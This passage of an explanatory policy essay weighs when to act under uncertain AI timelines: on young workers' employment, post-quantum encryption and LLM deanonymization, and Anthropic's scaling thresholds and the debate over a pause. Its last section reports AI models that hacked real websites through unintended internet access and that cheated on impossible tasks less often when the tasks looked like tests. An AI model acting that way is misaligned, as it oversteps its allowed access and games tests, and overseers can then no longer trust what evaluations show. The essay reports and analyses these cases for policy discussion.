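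LEAP, the monthly panel of AI experts, provides some evidence that people respond this way. When its members answered similar questions in February 2026, they thought rapid progress was more likely than the respondents to Karger and colleagues' survey did, but the two groups' economic forecasts were similar.

The formula for the cost of delay includes F, the chance that a capability arrives in time to matter, and D, the damage that a response would prevent. Forecasters could agree on F and still disagree on D. A labour ministry would therefore probably learn more from studying how firms adopt AI, and what happens to their workers, than from another survey about when AGI will arrive.

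Timelines matter more for the worst outcomes. The chance of rapid AI progress is about 14%, and the chance that labor force participation then falls below 45% is also about 14%, so the chance of both is about 2%. If rapid progress became certain, the chance of both would rise to 14%, and a government would have good reason to spend several times as much on protection against mass job loss.

### Young workers

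The best evidence about AI's effects so far concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, an American payroll company, for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They found no evidence of widespread job losses. Total employment at the firms in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

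Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment has fallen by about 11% since 2022 in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the less exposed ones. The researchers describe this as a 19% gap, because employment in the more exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as it did in the less exposed ones. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

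Most of the change comes from firms hiring fewer young people, and little from firms dismissing them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it to assist their work.

AI may not be the cause of the employment gap. Employment trends in exposed occupations already differed somewhat before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic, and the gap shrinks after adjusting for education. It is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI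 is responsible.

Karger and colleagues cite work by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found a similar decline among young Danish workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were directly replacing these workers, the decline should be larger at firms that use it. AI could still be a cause, since a firm might stop hiring because it expects to use AI later, but the Danish finding makes other explanations more plausible.

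In France, the pattern is closer to the American one. The Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer people are also leaving their jobs, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. So young people can find it much harder to get a first job even while firms' headcounts stay the same.

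The signs are clearest in computer programming. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in the sector has fallen over the past two years in both France and the United States, while the value it produces has been rising. Higher productivity would explain this much better than weak demand for software would.

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey predicted which occupations would grow by 2030, and their predictions were unrelated to a widely used measure of exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a version of the same measure and find that it separates growing occupations from shrinking ones among young workers. The difference across all ages is small so far, so the economists may be right about total employment but miss what happens to new entrants.

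Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, and firms expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

### What economists and the public support

Karger and colleagues also asked about policies. Five of their proposals would help workers or redistribute money:

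- Retraining: up to $25,000 a year for up to two years for displaced workers in industries at high risk of automation.
- Better unemployment insurance: 75% of previous salary for up to 18 months for workers displaced by automation.
- Universal basic income: $1,000 a month for every adult.
- Compute tax: a tax on heavy users of electricity for AI, with the revenue going to consumers.
- Job guarantee: a federal job paying at least $15 an hour for any adult who wants one.

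A sixth proposal would spend public money on speeding up AI development.

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Effect on participation in 2030, as economists expect AI to develop | Effect if progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | 71.8% | 78.5% | +0.5 points | +1 point |
| Better unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 64.0% | None | None |
| Universal basic income | 37.4% | 47.9% | −2 points | −2 points |
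| Compute tax | 30.5% | 55.2% | None | None |
| Job guarantee | 13.7% | 57.1% | +1 point | +2 points |

The effects in the table are economists' median predictions. The economists considered more than growth and participation when judging the policies. Most opposed a job guarantee, although they expected it to raise participation more than any other policy. They supported better unemployment insurance, which they expected to affect neither growth nor participation, and some valued it as a way to stabilise society.

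The public supports a job guarantee much more than economists do, and different expectations about the speed of AI progress don't explain the gap. The two groups give moderate or rapid progress almost the same chance, and their forecasts of growth and labor force participation differ only modestly. They would probably still disagree about this policy even if they agreed on an AI timeline.

It is harder to tell whether individual economists would change their views if they expected faster progress, because the researchers asked about support for policies without specifying a scenario. Economists expected retraining to raise labor force participation twice as much if progress was rapid, but several worried that AI might advance faster than people could retrain. Some respondents thought that rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable. For each of the six policies, the economists' median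 estimate of the chance that the United States would adopt it by the end of 2026 was 15% or lower.

The two policies that economists like most are both for people who have lost a job. A graduate whom no firm has hired has not been displaced and has no previous salary to replace. Given the evidence on young workers, these policies could therefore miss many of the people whom AI may already be harming, unless lawmakers extended them to new entrants.

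### Waiting for job losses to appear in the data

A government has good reasons to wait for clear evidence of job losses before it acts. Widespread losses have not appeared, and economists don't know what even very capable AI would do to employment. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury, says that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect because too little time has passed and firms' adoption is still modest. It adds that some firms blame AI for job cuts they make for other reasons. A government that reacted to every job cut blamed on AI could easily pay for the wrong programme.

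The main objection to waiting for evidence is that it adds to the years needed to set up retraining and benefit systems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not document the gap among young workers until almost three years after the release of ChatGPT, and a year later they still could not say how much of it was due to AI.

If AI began to displace large numbers of workers in 2027, lawmakers needed three years of data to be convinced, and a new system took another three years to set up, help would arrive in 2033 (all these figures are invented). In the economists' forecasts, rapid progress makes labour force participation 2.4 percentage points lower in 2030 than slow progress would, and 4.2 points lower in 2050. More than half of the 2050 effect would come by 2030, when about 6.5 million people would already have left the labour force. If lawmakers had built the system in advance, they could have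 helped many of those people as soon as they lost their jobs.

Even so, a government can pay benefits to people who have been out of work for a year, although it cannot easily make up for the lost time. This partial remedy makes waiting easier to defend for job losses than for biological weapons or loss of control.

The cost of preparing too early also depends on the policy. Unemployment insurance pays out only when people lose their jobs, so if AI displaces nobody, a more generous version costs little beyond its setup and payments to workers displaced by other automation. A basic income of $1,000 a month would cost about $3 trillion a year whether or not AI displaced anyone. It therefore makes sense to improve unemployment insurance before the evidence is clear, but to require much stronger evidence before introducing a basic income.

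Some support for displaced workers, like DNA screening, is worth having even if AI progress stalls. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive of an American programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. This type of support shortened unemployment by about four months on average, raised workers' total earnings by more than $18,000 and paid for itself. Such a programme might not work as well if millions of people needed it at once and had fewer jobs to move into.

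Governments could also pass laws now that take effect only when job losses reach some level. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* describes one such proposal from Andy Hall of Stanford, who wants AI companies to build measurement systems and self-activating policy triggers. Hall prefers this to a new social contract that the public has not asked for. The brief also notes that *The Economist* has urged governments to prepare their safety nets for a "jobs apocalypse". The two proposals are compatible, since a trigger is useful only if it activates a working safety net.

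It is difficult to choose what a trigger should measure. One based on layoffs would have missed the decline in employment among young workers, because firms mostly stopped hiring them instead of laying them off. The unemployment rate might not work, since people who give up looking for a job no longer count as unemployed. If AI progresses rapidly, economists expect the rate to reach only 6% by 2050, even though they think millions of people would leave the labour force. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenario, everyone keeps working while wages fall by about 85%, so a trigger that didn't measure wages would never activate.

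## Privacy: data collected now and exploited later

A trigger like the one proposed for job losses would do little to protect privacy. A government can compensate people for a year out of work, but nobody can make a medical record secret again after a stranger has copied it. The copy lasts while the tools for reading and interpreting it improve, so even someone who expects powerful AI to be decades away can have good reason to protect data now.

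Data collected now may be exploited later. Spies copy encrypted records in the hope of eventually reading them, and language models are getting better at tracing text published under false names to the people who wrote it.

### Mosca's inequality

Most secure internet traffic depends on *public-key cryptography*, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line. To break it, an attacker must solve mathematical problems that take ordinary computers far too long. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, could solve them. Nobody has built one that large, but an eavesdropper can record traffic now and store it until somebody does. Security officials call this *harvest now, decrypt later*.

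Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, proposed a simple test for whether to worry. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the years needed to change the systems that protect it, and Z the years until someone can break the encryption. Then act now if:

X + Y > Z

Suppose records must stay secret for X years and replacing the current encryption takes Y years. If the replacement starts today, the last records sent under the old encryption must stay secret until X + Y years from now. If the old encryption is broken before then, anyone who kept copies can read those records while they still need to be secret.

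For health records, *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) puts X at 25 to 50 years or more and Y at two to five years. X is long because it depends on the patient's lifetime, not on how long the law requires hospitals to keep files. For Z, Shaw's *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) uses a 2025 survey in which 26 experts put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within 15. Shaw fits one curve to the higher figures and another to the lower ones, which gives medians of about 10 and 15 years.

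| Data | X | Y | X + Y | If Z is 10 | If Z is 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical records, highest estimates | 50 | 5 | 55 | Act now | Act now |
| Medical records, lowest estimates | 25 | 2 | 27 | Act now | Act now |
| Bank records | 10 | 3 | 13 | Act now | Can wait |
| Web shop orders | 4 | 3 | 7 | Can wait | Can wait |

The secrecy periods for the bank and the shop are typical values from Shaw's examples, and the three years for changing their systems is an invented figure. The disputed date changes the answer only for the bank. A hospital should start changing its systems now unless it is confident the encryption will last at least 27 years.

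*A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2026) suggests setting a deadline for protecting each record by subtracting the number of years it must stay secret from the year a quantum computer can break current encryption. If that happens in 2041, records that must stay secret for 25 years have needed better protection since 2016. Better encryption will not protect records that spies have already copied, but it will protect those that hospitals have yet to send.

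### What another year costs

The inequality gives only a yes or a no. Shaw estimates how much is lost by waiting, and a simplified version of the formula is:

cost of one year's delay = V × h × F(X)

Here V is the damage if attackers read a year's worth of new records, h is the share they can copy, and F(X) is the chance that the encryption fails within X years.

For copied records, a delay matters if the capability arrives at any time while the records are still sensitive, and not only during the extra years before the response is ready. That is a much longer period, so the forecast matters less. Shaw's two curves give these chances:

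| Years the record must stay secret | Chance of failure in that time, earlier forecast | Later forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 22% | 8% |
| 10 | 49% | 28% |
| 25 | 92% | 85% |

For data that must stay secret for five years, the expected harm from delay is more than two and a half times as high under the earlier forecast as under the later one. For data that must stay secret for 25 years, the two estimates differ by less than a tenth, although the forecast curves are extrapolated beyond 15 years.

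Shaw applied the full model to four publicly documented systems. The arrival date of quantum computers explained 3–17% of the uncertainty in the losses they would cause, while the value of the data and the amount of new data each year explained 73–91%. In a national identity system, adding the quantum threat moved the packets of personal data sent from enrolment centres from sixth priority to first. Their expected loss from ordinary attacks was about $10,000 a year, compared with about $800,000 from later decryption. In a banking system, adding the threat changed none of the priorities.

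The medical-records system was the only one of the four whose order of priorities depended on the arrival date. A hospital should therefore start protecting its databases whichever date is assumed, but the date may affect which ones it protects first. All of these results are illustrative because Shaw based the assumed inputs on public documents. An earlier draft overstated the value of two kinds of data about tenfold.

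Attackers also have costs, which Mosca's inequality leaves out. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) points out that some systems protect each session separately, while in others a single key opens a whole archive. Where sessions are separate, a foreign intelligence service might pay to decrypt a minister's psychiatric history but would be unlikely to pay to decrypt everyone's blood tests, so the average patient is in less danger than the inequality implies. However, a hospital can't know which of its 20-year-old patients will be ministers at 45.

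Ordinary theft also affects which protections should come first. If hackers will probably use weak passwords to steal a hospital's records within a few years, the hospital should fix the passwords before adding new encryption to its network traffic, because the encryption would prevent less harm.

### What AI found in November 2026

The remedy for harvesting is *post-quantum cryptography*, which uses problems that should be too hard even for quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, has approved ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, which show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Both rely on *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. These lattices are *structured*, meaning they have algebraic patterns that make the calculations faster but might also help an attacker.

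AI has begun to test these methods. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, though it did not affect any system in use. On November 30, the company published a more important result, a quantum algorithm that one of its models produced for certain structured-lattice problems.

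The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. With other settings fixed, its running time grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured part of the lattice. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, it takes 2^64 steps when n is 256 and 2^100 when n is 1,024. An attack that also took 2^64 steps when n is 256 but grew exponentially with n would take 2^256 steps when n is 1,024. Making the structured parts bigger therefore adds much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

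The standards, however, keep n at 256 and add more parts to increase security. The constants that the simple formula ignores are also enormous. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need far less computation but are still far from practical.

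The panel expects the new attack to improve soon, but nobody knows whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. Anthropic found no better ways to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, and some of its results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower but give attackers less structure to exploit.

Delaying the switch because of this result would be a mistake. As CIRG explains, a quantum computer could break today's encryption with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards and that organisations should "aggressively accelerate" their plans. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advised those already using the standards to do nothing for now, since a mistake made while changing keys in a hurry is a bigger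 risk than the attack.

Still, the result shows that AI could shorten Z for the replacement encryption as well as for the old one. Forecasts of when engineers will build a quantum computer do not account for this. CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery does not break them all. It also recommends designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly, which reduces Y for every future switch and helps whatever Z turns out to be.

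### The discovery that officials have not described

Two days after Anthropic's announcement, three US agencies said that AI companies had told the government about new findings that weaken some of the encryption used today. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

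Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that this discovery was separate from Anthropic's. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needs a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it. If the attack works on ordinary computers, Z could be much shorter for the affected algorithms than any survey about quantum computers implies.

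Outside experts have tried to identify which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common form of public-key cryptography, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The evidence is that the NSA told operators to find and remove these curves but allowed some larger alternatives as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replies that the agency's earlier guidance already specified those alternatives. The NSA would probably have written much the same list even without a new attack, so the list is weak evidence of one. Valsorda and Hurst both recommend switching faster.

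### Government deadlines

The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), sets the main American deadlines. It brought the government-wide target forward by four to five years from the previous date of 2035 (The Hacker News, 2026). National security systems follow separate NSA rules with a January 1 deadline (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026).

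| Systems | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| US national security systems, under the NSA's rules | January 1, 2027 |
| Important US federal systems, for agreeing on keys | End of 2030 |
| Important US federal systems, for digital signatures | End of 2031 |
| US federal contractors, under a rule still to be made | End of 2030 |
| Highest-priority systems in the UK | End of 2030 |

Britain has not changed its date since the discovery, but Whitehouse said that such deadlines "aren't optional".

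A good reason to change the key exchange method before the signature method is that an attacker can record a key exchange now and break it later, but usually cannot use a forged signature to log in to a system years ago. For logins, X is therefore close to zero, and the danger is that the machine arrives before the switch is finished. On Shaw's curves, the chance of that is 8–22% for a switch that takes five years, and another year of delay adds three to six percentage points. For records that must stay secret for 25 years, a year's delay exposes an extra year of records to an 85–92% chance of failure.

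The order sets no deadline for operators of critical infrastructure who are not government contractors, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026). Many private hospitals may therefore have no federal deadline for protecting records that should already be secure.

Parts of the switch to post-quantum encryption are nevertheless well under way. Ryan lists Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage among the products that use ML-KEM, and Martin reports that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. A patient who reads test results on an up-to-date phone may get the change through a routine update, but old hospital equipment that nobody can update is a harder problem.

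### Tracing anonymous text to its author

Encryption cannot protect information that its owner has already published. In 2006 Netflix released about 100 million film ratings from nearly 500,000 customers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, found that eight ratings and their approximate dates could single out 99% of the customers in the data, even if two of the ratings were wrong. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest, but it could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

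That attack needed neatly organised data, but language models can infer personal facts from ordinary writing. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models could infer facts such as age, income, occupation and place of residence from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The paper checked the guesses against labels that people had assigned after reading the same comments, so some of the guesses counted as correct may be wrong.

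Stronger models did better on the same text. A small version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51%, the largest version 66% and GPT-4 85%. The users wrote their comments between 2012 and 2016, when no such tool existed. Even users who judged the risk well by the standards of the time could have revealed more than they intended.

More recent experiments test whether models can identify people as well as infer facts about them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could match accounts belonging to the same person. They linked users of the technology forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, matched Reddit accounts across film communities, and split users' histories into two periods to see whether models could match the two parts. At best, the models found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct.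 At that level of accuracy, the best method without a language model found almost none.

These success rates may not carry over to people who carefully hide their identities. To check the answers, the researchers needed accounts whose owners they already knew or user histories they had split themselves. The Hacker News users, for example, had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities before the researchers removed the links.

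Accuracy also depends on how many of the accounts have a match to find. If all 1,000 accounts in a set had one, the best result would mean about 680 correct matches and 76 wrong ones. If only 100 had one, and the model still named the wrong person for 7.6% of accounts, whether or not they had a match, it would produce 68 correct matches and 76 wrong ones. An employer hunting for an anonymous critic could easily punish the wrong person. Better models would reduce this privacy harm, while cheap, careless use would increase it.

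A smaller test used interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. The release contained 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they used AI, including 125 with scientists. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined 24 of the scientists' interviews and used widely available models to link six of them to particular scientific works, which in some cases identified the person interviewed. Scientists are unusually easy to trace because they publish under their own names, so the rate would probably be lower for most other professions. But it took only weeks to break the anonymity of some transcripts, and by then they were already public.

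The relevant AI capability already threatens careless authors, but it may not threaten careful ones until next year, or ever. Both groups can protect themselves only before they publish.

### Which protections work soonest

The available remedies differ most in how quickly they start to help and in what they sacrifice.

| Remedy | Lead time | Main cost | What it cannot protect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
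| Collecting less | Almost none for new data | Lost research and services | Data already collected |
| Deleting old data | Days to months, longer for backups | Permanent loss of future uses | Copies that other people hold |
| Changing encryption | Two to five years for health records, much less where updates are automatic | Equipment and staff time | Traffic already copied, and published text |
| Legal limits | Often several years | Compliance, and lost uses | Data held by criminals and foreign spies |

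Mosca (2017) warned in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk* that a rushed change of encryption would be expensive and disruptive and would leave systems vulnerable. Starting early avoids a choice between rushing and leaving records exposed.

Legal limits take a long time to put in place. The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, in January 2012, and it took effect in May 2018. If lawmakers wait until many patients have been re-identified before starting on a similar law, they could leave people exposed for another six years. Still, a law can stop a legitimate company from using records it is able to read, which encryption can't do.

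Collecting less can make up for some of the time slower remedies take. Suppose a hospital needs four years to change its encryption. If it immediately cuts the sensitive data it sends by a quarter, it avoids as much exposure over those four years as it would by finishing the switch a year early. It could often do this by sending insurers only the few lines they need instead of whole files.

### The case for keeping and sharing data

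Early restrictions also harm people, though those people are harder to identify. A drug's side effects may take 30 years to appear, and a hospital that deletes its records after ten years can't help anyone find them. Better AI makes this loss larger, because a model that can infer a patient's identity from scattered details may also be able to detect an illness that doctors missed. Even the Netflix contest achieved its purpose, since the winning team improved the company's predictions by 10%.

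Deletion is also irreversible, so deleting all data that might become dangerous would guard against a permanent loss of privacy by permanently losing whatever benefits the data could bring. It makes more sense to delete data with little plausible use, such as old location logs from an advertising app, than to delete cancer records.

Hospitals can usually keep valuable records unpublished, let approved researchers analyse them on a secure system, and release only the results. This is slower and more expensive than putting a file online, it excludes some researchers, and a thief could still break in. But hospitals can still publish the records later if they decide the risk is small, whereas publication can't be undone.

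The objection hardly applies to changing encryption. Doctors and approved researchers can read the same records as before, so the switch takes money and effort but doesn't sacrifice medical knowledge. A hospital can start without knowing when a quantum computer will arrive or deciding how much privacy patients should give up for research.

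## Existential risk: Anthropic's threshold and the argument over a pause

Some AI companies have tried to make their plans for existential risk independent of forecasts, just as a hospital can start changing its encryption without knowing when anyone will be able to break it. They set a capability threshold and promise to take precautions when their models reach it, whenever that is. This protects people only if the company notices in time and the precautions are strong enough. Between August and December 2026, Anthropic reported that it had not reached one of its thresholds, then declared that it had, and then delayed its next model.

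### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has four thresholds. An AI system is *misaligned* if it has goals that its developers did not intend.

| Danger | What AI would have to be able to do |
| --- | --- |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them |
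| New types of chemical and biological weapons | Replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Misaligned AI in positions of trust | Carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Do the work of large, top research teams, or dramatically speed it up |

The fourth threshold matters most here, because AI that speeds up AI research could bring on the other dangers very quickly. Anthropic will treat it as met in either of two cases:

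- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress is going dramatically faster, probably because AI is automating the research.

The second case requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a pace twice the fastest it sustained before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

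In Anthropic's example of the doubling, a company might triple both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient.

Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the normal pace of progress, is meant as a warning. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's description of what it fears most, which is effective compute growing by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, a thousandfold increase would fit a little over three years of progress into one, so the danger begins at about three times the normal pace. If the pace doubled every year (an invented rate), it would go from the warning level to the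 danger level in about eight months. Any precaution that takes longer than that would have to begin before the warning.

The policy once required Anthropic to stop training if a model reached certain thresholds, unless the company could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

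The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security projects, AI analysis of comprehensive logs from its development work, systematic tests for misalignment, and outside review of its risk reports. Its recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. A developer should be able to make a strong case that state-backed hackers could not cause a catastrophe with stolen models, that even its own chief executive could not cause one by misusing them, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if its rivals don't, so reaching the threshold does not oblige it to pause.

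### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published a risk report on August 14 that covers the period to July 15 (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an internal system, "Model 2", that seemed more powerful than its best released model, but the company was not slowing development broadly (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)).

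The first test for automated research is whether a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, and the company's models were some way below that threshold. Anthropic asked models to find the causes of technical problems that its employees had already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them, and Mowshowitz reports that the company thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%.

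The second test was much closer. Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the company was less sure. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

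METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the "early warning threshold", which seems to be its name for the doubling. These conclusions are compatible because a warning should come while the risk is still low.

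The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small for anyone to measure. METR's later estimate of Anthropic's speedup had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Readers of the public report would have concluded that the company was below the threshold, and readers of the private one that the company couldn't tell. It is also hard to see why a company whose estimate was almost 2, and whose models were still improving, did not already *expect* to reach 2.

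METR had disagreed with Anthropic before. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, says that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

### The declaration of November 10

At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra wrote on November 6 that the company seemed to have crossed it already. On November 10, Anthropic amended the S-1 to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

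The policy allows this for a good reason: a company that waits to observe a doubling needs months of data, and by then it may have little time left to respond. The declaration came 118 days after the date to which METR's doubts applied, and at double the old pace, those four months would bring eight months' worth of progress.

However, a threshold that counts expectations relies partly on forecasting, which thresholds were supposed to avoid. It also gives the company some freedom to choose when it starts expecting something, which outsiders can't easily check. Mowshowitz takes such policies seriously but not literally. If a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Mowshowitz would expect the company to change the threshold or find some way to ignore it. The company would probably also act on an obviously dangerous model that was technically below the threshold. If so, the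 public should pay more attention to the judgement of the people running the company than to the policy's exact wording.

One firm consequence of the declaration is that Anthropic must now obtain a full outside review whenever a risk report covers models past this threshold and leaves out evidence readers would need to judge the risk.

### Six weeks, or two to three days

Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in a September essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). On November 30, he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its *weights*, the numbers that make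 up a trained model, from theft. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called it "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project was more skeptical. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), its forecasters estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. This is probably partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, so its staff can keep improving the methods they will use in January. Other companies have not stopped either.

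The difference matters for safeguards that will take about a year to prepare. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave roughly even odds that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. If we spread that 50% evenly over the 13 months after Amodei's announcement, each day accounts for about 0.13 percentage points. Delaying arrival by a full six weeks would then reduce the chance of it happening before 2028 by about 5 points, compared with 0.3 points for a delay of two and a half days.

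But this calculation covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Amodei's stated aim was to make one model safer and harder to steal, and six weeks of work could achieve that even if the date doesn't change. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, also points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than the delay. Outsiders can't yet tell how much either measure has improved the model.

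### The case for stopping now

Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They argue that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, companies are not on track to align it. A misaligned one could help design its own successors. They also think China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps the weights.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress and thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, argued for an immediate pause in TIME in October.

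The argument for acting before the danger is certain has two main premises: that people could not undo a permanent loss of control, and that decisive evidence may come too late. Anthropic's August report gives some support for the second. In one of the company's evaluations, AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only during a large review of old records, which it began because of incidents at OpenAI. These incidents did not cause a catastrophe, but a later review would be much less useful if a more capable model had escaped.

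Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. In an experiment that Mowshowitz describes, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means. The model cheated often on impossible programming tasks, but significantly less when the task looked like a test for cheating. If later models behave well mainly when a task looks like a test, good results will be weak evidence that they are safe.

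Faster progress makes late evidence a bigger problem. Suppose that, at the old pace, clear signs of danger would appear a year before the point of no return, and that countries need a year to agree on a pause (both figures are invented). They would finish just in time. At double the pace, they would be six months late, and at triple the pace, eight months late. This part of the argument depends on how fast AI improves after the warning, not on when the warning comes.

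The call for an immediate pause depends on when a superhuman AI researcher is expected. Lifland and colleagues make it conditional on one arriving in 2027. If they became convinced it would arrive in 2045, they could still favour a pause before that level, but governments would have years to negotiate it. Christiano similarly uses his date to decide when the pause should start, but would end it based on the state of alignment and security.

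Researchers would probably learn more from each month of a pause if it began at the last safe moment, because they could then study models much closer to the dangerous ones. But that moment is hard to recognise. In July, Anthropic could not tell whether it had crossed a threshold it had defined itself, even though it had better data on its own progress than anyone else.

### If only one company pauses

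Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone is that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, while careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic has made some commitments that apply when it can be confident its competitors are taking equal care. But it warns in its policy that it will often lack the information to know whether they are.

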